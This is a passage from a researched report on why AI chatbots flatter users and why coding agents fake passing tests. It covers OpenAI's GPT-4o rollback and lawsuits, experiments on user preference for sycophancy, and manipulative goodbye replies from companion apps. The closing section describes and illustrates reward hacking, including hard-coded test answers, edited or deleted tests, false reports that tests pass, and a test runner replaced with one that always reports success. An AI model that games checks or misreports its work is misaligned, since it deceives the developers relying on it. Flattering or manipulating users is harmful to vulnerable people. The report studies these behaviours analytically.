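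In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This suggests the company had become willing to act on its own monitoring, although the rollback came after the launch.

The evidence on the other main promises is mixed:

| Promise | Public evidence up to August 2026 |
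|---|---|
| A choice of default personalities | Carried out in 2025, with options such as "candid" and "friendly" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) |
| Public input into default behavior | Used in the Model Spec revision of September 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Announcing even subtle updates | Several changes of tone have their own release notes |
| Listing known limitations | Done for two releases in June 2025; missing from the notes on tone changes in February and March 2026 |
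| An opt-in "alpha" test phase before some launches | Not mentioned in the release notes |
| More weight on long-term satisfaction | No technical details in the release notes or these system cards |
| More weight on expert spot checks | No way to tell from outside |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. A Georgetown Law review of the promises in July 2025 found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The later system cards contain many more numbers, which also come from OpenAI.

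### The cost, and who forced the reversal

The clearest harm to OpenAI itself was to its reputation. Its chief executive had praised the new personality on Friday and disowned it by Monday, and the company had to explain publicly why it had overruled its own testers. The ChatGPT teams also had to spend time finding the cause, gathering in an improvised war room in San Francisco on Monday, and the rollback removed whatever improvements HH had made to memory and problem solving. OpenAI has not put a figure on any of these losses.

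No one has published a loss of revenue or subscribers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback and 800 million by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. As with Cursor, growth that fast would hide a small loss. Withdrawing the update, known as HH, may even have reduced use of ChatGPT, at least in the short run, because users in A/B tests came back to HH more often.

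OpenAI has not said exactly what persuaded it to reverse the update, but the order of events rules out some explanations. Staff objections were not enough on their own, because the Model Behavior team had objected before the launch and been overruled. Those objections may still have helped OpenAI diagnose the problem faster once complaints arrived. Press pressure seems to have come mostly after OpenAI made its decision, which it had done by Sunday. The accounts in Fortune and VentureBeat (2025) appeared after the rollback had begun. Journalists' interest better explains why OpenAI published a second, much fuller post-mortem. Willison had called the first one "relatively thin" and reported hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

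The remaining explanation is public complaints from users. They objected immediately, on the same platform where Altman had promoted the update, and their examples were funny enough to spread. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The users could also point to the Model Spec, which made it hard for OpenAI to defend the behavior as a matter of taste. They were probably a small, unrepresentative minority. OpenAI has never published the ratings from that weekend, and it is quite possible that most people were still giving the update a thumbs-up when the company withdrew it.

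The complaints also got the update withdrawn because it was easy to reverse. OpenAI had the previous version ready and could restore it in about a day. OpenAI kept GG, which had a milder form of the same fault. GG drew fewer complaints, and replacing it would have meant giving up gains in math, science and coding.

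## What happened when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering?

The restored, milder version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from the menu. Three days later, after many complaints, Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return.

GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own tests, and outside researchers also found it safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, and psychiatrists from a Stanford lab compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's condition. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. A lab at MIT also found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better but still responded poorly to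 people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Many users hated the change. According to the technology newsletter Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, ChatGPT's Reddit forum filled with complaints almost immediately. Some people had lost a model their work depended on, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. For others the loss was personal. One user declared "I'm done" in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, accusing OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and writing that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

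Besides making concessions over GPT-4o's personality, Altman raised the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. He said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work.

OpenAI changed the model's tone, its abilities and the user's control over it on the same day, without warning, so the backlash is weak evidence of how users react to reduced flattery alone. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

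Warmth doesn't require sycophancy, since criticism of a weak business plan can still be friendly. OpenAI relied on this difference after August, when it tried to restore ChatGPT's warmth without the flattery. Outsiders can't easily check whether it succeeded, because its later system cards contain no separate sycophancy scores.

### Code Orange

In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one. According to OpenAI, an update that month also made the model better at recognizing users in distress.

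Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

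This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI itself saw a commercial cost in the safer model, because Turley was writing for his colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's unpopularity. But it is one executive's judgment, reported without the usage data behind it. Rivals had been improving their own chatbots, which could have slowed ChatGPT's growth regardless of its personality. The New York Times article appeared a month before the deadline, so it can't show whether OpenAI met the goal.

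A company can aim for more daily users without intending to flatter them. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But usage figures can't distinguish people who return because ChatGPT helped them from those who return because they have grown dependent on it. OpenAI had reason to take dependence seriously. In late 2024, its researchers and an MIT team analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

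### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's admirers kept pressing OpenAI. During a livestreamed question session in October, questions about the model outnumbered all others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Altman acknowledged that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was harming others, and promised to keep it available to paying adults.

About three months later, on January 29, 2026, OpenAI changed its mind and announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface for the time being. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI officials had also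 said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. If OpenAI was counting against its 800 million weekly users, 0.1% is 800,000 people. Free users had lost access in August, so the figure partly reflects who could choose the model. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, and those subscribers kept choosing an old model over the default.

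More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement, including one for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". A researcher at Syracuse University analyzed posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them, so the protest probably also included people who had not bonded with the chatbot. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account deserves the same caution as accounts of harm, because nobody can know what he would have done without the model.

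Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's report gives the number of cancellations. If 800,000 subscribers each paid the standard $20 a month and all of them cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year. The real loss was almost certainly much smaller, because most people who are annoyed with a product keep using it.

There is even less evidence that the change reduced ChatGPT's market share. ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users between August and November 2025, though it could still have lost share if its rivals grew faster. As with Cursor, user totals can't show why any particular customer left.

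### How many users came to harm

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These estimates count people who show signs of trouble, whatever the cause, including some people with psychosis who would use ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them. To find the chatbot's contribution, OpenAI would need to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or compare models with each other. Comparing models would be hard for the months when GPT-4o was the default, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The published figures therefore describe ChatGPT after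 OpenAI had made it safer.

Rare conditions are also hard to measure accurately. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and more than half of those would be false alarms. A detector that missed most real cases could instead make the estimate too low. Mental health professionals interviewed by the Times thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

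Reporters have counted far fewer but more serious cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most involving GPT-4o. Platformer reports that The Wall Street Journal examined 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them.

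Like the incident databases, these collections cannot be used to calculate a rate, and they probably miss many people who are still in a delusion and see no reason to contact a reporter or a support group. GPT-4o's large share of the Human Line cases is also hard to interpret because it was the default model of the most popular chatbot for over a year. Unlike a percentage of "possible signs", these counts do show that severe cases exist.

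### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI's legal costs from GPT-4o began with a lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against the company and Altman on August 26, 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide on April 11 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. For the strict liability claim, his parents do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm.

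The Raines allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports the claim that OpenAI already had technology for blocking users and used it for requests for copyrighted material but not for conversations about self-harm.

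OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company's November 2025 reply blamed Raine's "misuse" and pointed out that its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. OpenAI claimed that Raine had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people close to him had ignored his pleas for help. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders cannot check the excerpts either side has chosen. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

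After the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It also announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress, Metz reported for Bloomberg.

On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits for six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", in the words of Fortune (2025). Their joint petition to San Francisco Superior Court (2025) lists the alleged defects: a memory that stockpiled intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which published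 the petition, rightly cautions that the petition is a partisan account.

The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o as a whole. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot explain Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release. If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback left most of the defect in place.

The negligence claims depend partly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she had seen vulnerable people rely on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Her statement may help the plaintiffs, although OpenAI could have known of a general danger without knowing that GPT-4o was defective.

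### Where the cases stood in late 2026

On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco court brought twelve suits, including Raine's, under common management. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge also froze the cases until the assignment of a trial judge. He found that they were complex and suitable for coordination, and made no finding about GPT-4o. (The Decoder counts thirteen suits, probably because the plaintiffs had listed another one, which the judge declined to include.)

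The number has grown since. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put it at 33 on December 1, though that figure comes from one small local outlet. The headline refers to the family of Mathias Habib, 15, who died after what his father describes as a few conversations over three months. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) emphasize philosophical discussions that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering, which is a different complaint from simple flattery.

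State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on October 14. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. The states may have an easier task than the families, because a claim about misleading statements does not have to rest on proof of what caused a particular death.

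| Suit | Main allegation about the design | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* (August 2025) | GPT-4o fostered dependence and validated suicidal thoughts | OpenAI denies causation; coordinated in San Francisco |
| Seven suits (November 2025) | OpenAI released a sycophantic model despite internal warnings | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg (December 2025) | ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide | Federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt the case (Daily Journal) |
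| Eight states (October 2026) | False safety claims; sycophancy used to build dependency | Newly filed in eight state courts (Bernard and Hendrix) |
| *Habib*, *Hill* and *Works* (October 2026) | ChatGPT exploited vulnerabilities to create dependence | Lawyers expect them to join the coordinated cases |

The federal ruling in the Soelberg case was also procedural. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge doubted a related state case would settle every issue, and so let the federal one continue. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Those suits are not about flattery, but if other courts accept the argument, the strict liability claims over GPT-4o would also be at risk, though the negligence claims could survive.

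On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The size of any damages is therefore unknown.

### Why OpenAI kept GPT-4o and then dropped it

Keeping GPT-4o's agreeable personality and removing it were both commercially risky for OpenAI, but the consequences of removing it came much faster. Paying users got the model back within three days. By December 2026, the Raines' lawsuit had been going on for more than 15 months, and its main questions were still undecided.

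A simple model shows why that difference matters. Let $L$ be the revenue a company loses now by removing a popular but harmful trait. If it keeps the trait, it pays damages $D$ with probability $p$ after $T$ years. With a yearly discount rate $r$, keeping the trait looks cheaper whenever

$$L > \frac{pD}{(1+r)^T}$$

Suppose removing the trait costs $100 million, and keeping it carries a 30% chance of a $500 million judgment in four years. The expected damages are $150 million, but at a discount rate of 15% they are worth only about $86 million today, so a company that considers only its own money would keep the trait.

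OpenAI has not said that it reasoned this way, but the timing of its decisions fits. In August 2025, removing GPT-4o angered a large group of customers at once, and the company had not yet faced a wrongful-death suit. By late January 2026, it faced about a dozen suits, and nearly all use of GPT-4o had shifted to newer models. Removing the model would therefore anger fewer customers, while keeping it probably carried more legal risk. Concern for users could also explain the timing, since by then OpenAI had better evidence of harm and a safer replacement.

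The calculation leaves out most of the harm. Subscribers who missed GPT-4o could cancel, so their unhappiness threatened OpenAI's revenue immediately. A user in a delusion may be the product's most loyal customer, and that user's losses affect OpenAI only if someone sues. Some of the people harmed may never have been customers. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, before taking his own life, and the related state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death. If it did, the harm to her was an externality in the strictest sense and would not have shown up in ChatGPT's subscriber numbers.

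## Do people prefer and return to chatbots that flatter them?

The backlash against GPT-5 cannot show how much users missed GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI changed many other things the same day. Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery by giving people chatbots that differ mainly in how readily they agree. The results so far suggest that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that criticizes them, but may not want more flattery than today's products give.

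### Flattery in personal conflicts

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were downloadable open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

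The paper's main result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. For everyday advice alone, the increase was 48%, and humans endorsed the action 39% of the time. The 48% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the paper's chart subtracts the human rate from each model's rate. If so, the models endorsed the actions of people who asked for advice about 87% of the time. But the rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model meant 885 of 3,027. A model that usually gave a balanced answer could therefore still have a high endorsement rate.

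The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had ruled against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, after registering their analysis plans. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

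People who got the flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chats. The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic test. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

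Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. The results on trust and return matter more to a company. In the first and third experiments, participants trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect on willingness to return, so people seem to have liked the agreement itself.

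Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", even when it was only repeating their own view. Customers who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to complain or leave. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

However, the alternative in these experiments was a chatbot that told people they were wrong. A company trying to reduce flattery would probably choose something milder. The researchers did not test a neutral chatbot, partly because they found people often read neutral replies as tacit approval.

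### Extra flattery in economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead took a chatbot that was already agreeable and made it more so. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each one ten of 30 decision tasks. Some tasks had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on personal preferences, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. In most tasks, participants could earn money based on their choices.

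Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. The chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one had an extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been from 1 to 5. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. The experimenters carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants. This gave participants a weak incentive to choose carefully, since a careless answer could leave them with a chatbot they didn't want.

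The more sycophantic chatbot did slightly worse on all three measures. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. The first two differences are statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The third meets only a 10% threshold, so if flattery had no effect on demand, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in up to one experiment in ten.

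The standard error was 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points lower demand to almost no change. This is weak evidence that people avoid extra flattery, but fairly good evidence that they don't seek it out in this setting.

The choice of underlying model mattered more. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o. They didn't know which model they were using and had only a few minutes with it, which may explain why their preference differed from that of the people who campaigned to save GPT-4o. The campaigners had chosen that model themselves, and many had used it for months.

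The extra flattery may have done poorly because it made the advice less informative. The ordinary chatbot, which had typical levels of sycophancy, brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced errors on tasks with correct answers. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect on how far apart people's choices were. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

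### Why the two results can both be right

The two papers tested different amounts of flattery. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other chatbot disapproved of them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with a typical commercial level of flattery to a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, and the more sycophantic one did so in 77%. All 54 other models they tested also gave more supporting than opposing arguments.

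So one paper compared disapproval with normal flattery, and the other compared normal flattery with a larger dose. A single curve can fit both results. Let $s$ be the share of a chatbot's arguments that support the user, $s^*$ the share the user likes best, and

$$A(s) = -(s - s^*)^2$$

the chatbot's appeal. Suppose $s^* = 0.65$ and a disapproving chatbot has $s = 0.2$. Moving from 0.2 to 0.62 raises the appeal by about 0.20, while moving from 0.62 to 0.77 lowers it by only about 0.01. These numbers are invented, apart from the 62% and 77%, but they match the pattern of a clear gain in one paper and a tiny loss in the other.

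Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing products may already be close to the level of flattery users like best. If so, competition would tend to keep flattery near that level rather than steadily increase it, and would penalize a company that made its chatbot much more critical.

The topics also differed. Someone who earns a bonus for a correct tax calculation has a financial reason to want counterarguments, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mainly want support. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery could have stronger effects on topics closer to people's identity or ego.

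For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about personal topics with three unlabeled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, well above the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

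On personal topics, then, people prefer flattery even when the alternative isn't disapproving. This experiment did not test whether they would want more flattery than commercial chatbots already provide. The other 45% of participants preferred a less flattering chatbot, so there may be a market for one, at least if customers can choose.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. Some of the effect in the *Science* paper may therefore have come from disapproving replies in the comparison group, which made people more willing to apologize. This is only a possibility, because the two papers address different questions.

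In OpenAI's A/B test, users returned more often to HH, the update the company later withdrew. That result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people already have as much flattery as they want. But HH also had better memory and problem solving, and either could have brought people back.

### Flattery and heavy use

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a preference for a flattering chatbot fades with repeated use. They had people discuss personal topics with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. The study had 1,364 participants, including a control group with no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than with a neutral chatbot. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot also narrowed. Their satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged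 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

The appeal of flattery seems to last at least three weeks. But the researchers set the schedule, so the study cannot show whether people would have returned voluntarily.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. People who used it more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start.

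This is still only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to light or heavy use. They did not vary flattery either, but they randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, these people were less emotionally dependent than text users, so a feature that goes with longer use does not necessarily make people more dependent.

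*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied much heavier use, analyzing 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labeled the messages. In a sample, its labels matched the majority judgment of human reviewers 78% of the time.

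For each kind of message, the researchers estimated how many more messages followed in the same conversation, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or said that the user's ideas had grand significance. Telling users that their ideas had grand significance is a form of flattery, and it appeared in 37.5% of the chatbot's messages.

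These are correlations in a very unusual group. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to send and receive them. The researchers recruited people who had been harmed, many through a support group, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how often flattery leads to long conversations among ordinary users. Someone who received the same messages but dismissed them and closed the app would not be in the sample.

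### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which sell an artificial friend or partner, give more direct evidence that what a chatbot says can delay a user from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They mostly appeal to guilt and curiosity rather than use flattery, but these tactics raise the same commercial question of whether a behavior can increase use without benefiting the user.

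The audit covered six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the replies to these goodbyes by hand. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never responded manipulatively. The other five apps responded manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes (37.4%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

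To measure the effect, the researchers built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people imagined using a companion app, read one of these replies (the neutral one was now plainer) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

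| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
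| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement seems to refer to the number of messages after the curiosity hook. The hook increased the time people stayed about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

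The researchers found that curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement better than enjoyment did. They also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Some replies were polite, while others were along the lines of "Are you threatening me?" A company that tracked only messages or minutes would count all of these replies as engagement.

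Restraint, neediness and pressure to answer significantly increased people's intention to quit, but the curiosity hook and "You're leaving already?" did not. So the tactic that kept people longest did not measurably reduce customer loyalty, at least in an imagined scenario. If that holds in real apps, customers' reactions would give companies a reason to drop the farewells that make people want to quit, but little reason to drop the most effective one.

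The apps do not seem to have followed this incentive very closely. Curiosity hooks made up only about 16% of their manipulative replies, compared with 21% for neediness. A company that had carefully tuned its farewells for profit would probably have used curiosity hooks more often than neediness. Some of the replies may have come from chatbots playing clingy characters. For several of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users create the characters. The audit measured what the chatbots wrote, so it can't establish whether anyone at the companies intended it.

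### From engagement to revenue

None of these studies measured revenue or how many customers stayed with a live product over several months. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants choose a chatbot for one later conversation. De Freitas and colleagues measured how many minutes people kept chatting after saying goodbye, and had participants rate their intention to quit a fictional app.

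More use doesn't always mean more revenue. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carry advertising, so they can earn more when people use them longer. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber talks longer, and it has to pay for the additional computing. It benefits only if the longer use makes the subscriber more likely to renew or upgrade.

Small effects on renewal could still matter a lot. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, 28% of them remain after a year. If flattery raised the monthly rate to 91%, 32% would remain, or about 14% more paying customers. If users instead gradually lost trust in a chatbot that always agreed with them, a one-point drop in the monthly rate would reduce the number of paying customers by a similar proportion. To detect a difference between 90% and 91% in a single month, an experiment would need about 13,500 people in each group,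 using the usual statistical standards. None of these studies had nearly that many, but a company with millions of users could easily run such an experiment.

OpenAI has some evidence on this question, from the A/B test of HH and from the usage concerns behind its "Code Orange" in October 2025. Both concern how often people used ChatGPT, and in each the models differed in more than flattery. A better test would vary only how readily the chatbot agrees, keep each user on the same version for several months, and compare how many in each group are still paying at the end.

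## Why do coding agents fake passing tests?

Coding agents sometimes fake passing tests, mainly because developers train them on tasks where passing the tests earns the reward whether or not the code works. Few programmers would knowingly pay for an agent that does this, though a flattering chatbot may keep its customers.

### What a passing test proves

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used a simple version of this training at the UK government's AI Security Institute. For each programming problem, the model earned the main reward only if its code passed the tests, and a smaller reward for laying out its reasoning in the right format. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can repeat the process cheaply on a very large number of problems.

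But a test checks only the cases its author wrote down. Suppose a customer wants a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the test file contains three lists:

```python
assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
assert sort_list([9, 4]) == [4, 9]
assert sort_list([5, 5, 1]) == [1, 5, 5]
```

An agent could write this:

```python
def sort_list(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
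    if items == [9, 4]:
        return [4, 9]
    if items == [5, 5, 1]:
        return [1, 5, 5]
    return items
```

The function passes all three tests but returns any other list in its original order, with no error message. A developer could easily catch this by running it on thousands of random lists and comparing the results with those of a trusted sorting function, but most commercial software has no trusted second version to compare against.

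Special-casing of this kind leaves the tests unchanged, but an agent can also edit a test to expect the wrong output, delete it, or change the settings so that it never runs. It can write code that catches an error and continues, so that the program stops crashing but still doesn't work. It can also report that all the tests pass without having run any. A false report doesn't raise the agent's score on automated tests, so those scores alone can't explain it. It would raise the agent's score if a person or another model were grading its summary of the work, which makes it more like flattery.

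*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, gives examples of how inventive models can be. The researchers trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. On a task that required a compression algorithm, a model saved the data uncompressed in a separate file, returned a short string in its place, and had the decompressor read the file. The researchers had designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS-120b found one by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

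### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published in February 2025, gave an early public account of test faking in a commercial product. During its evaluations, Anthropic noticed that the model occasionally special-cased tests in products such as the coding agent Claude Code. Most often the model wrote code that directly returned the expected test values, but sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output.

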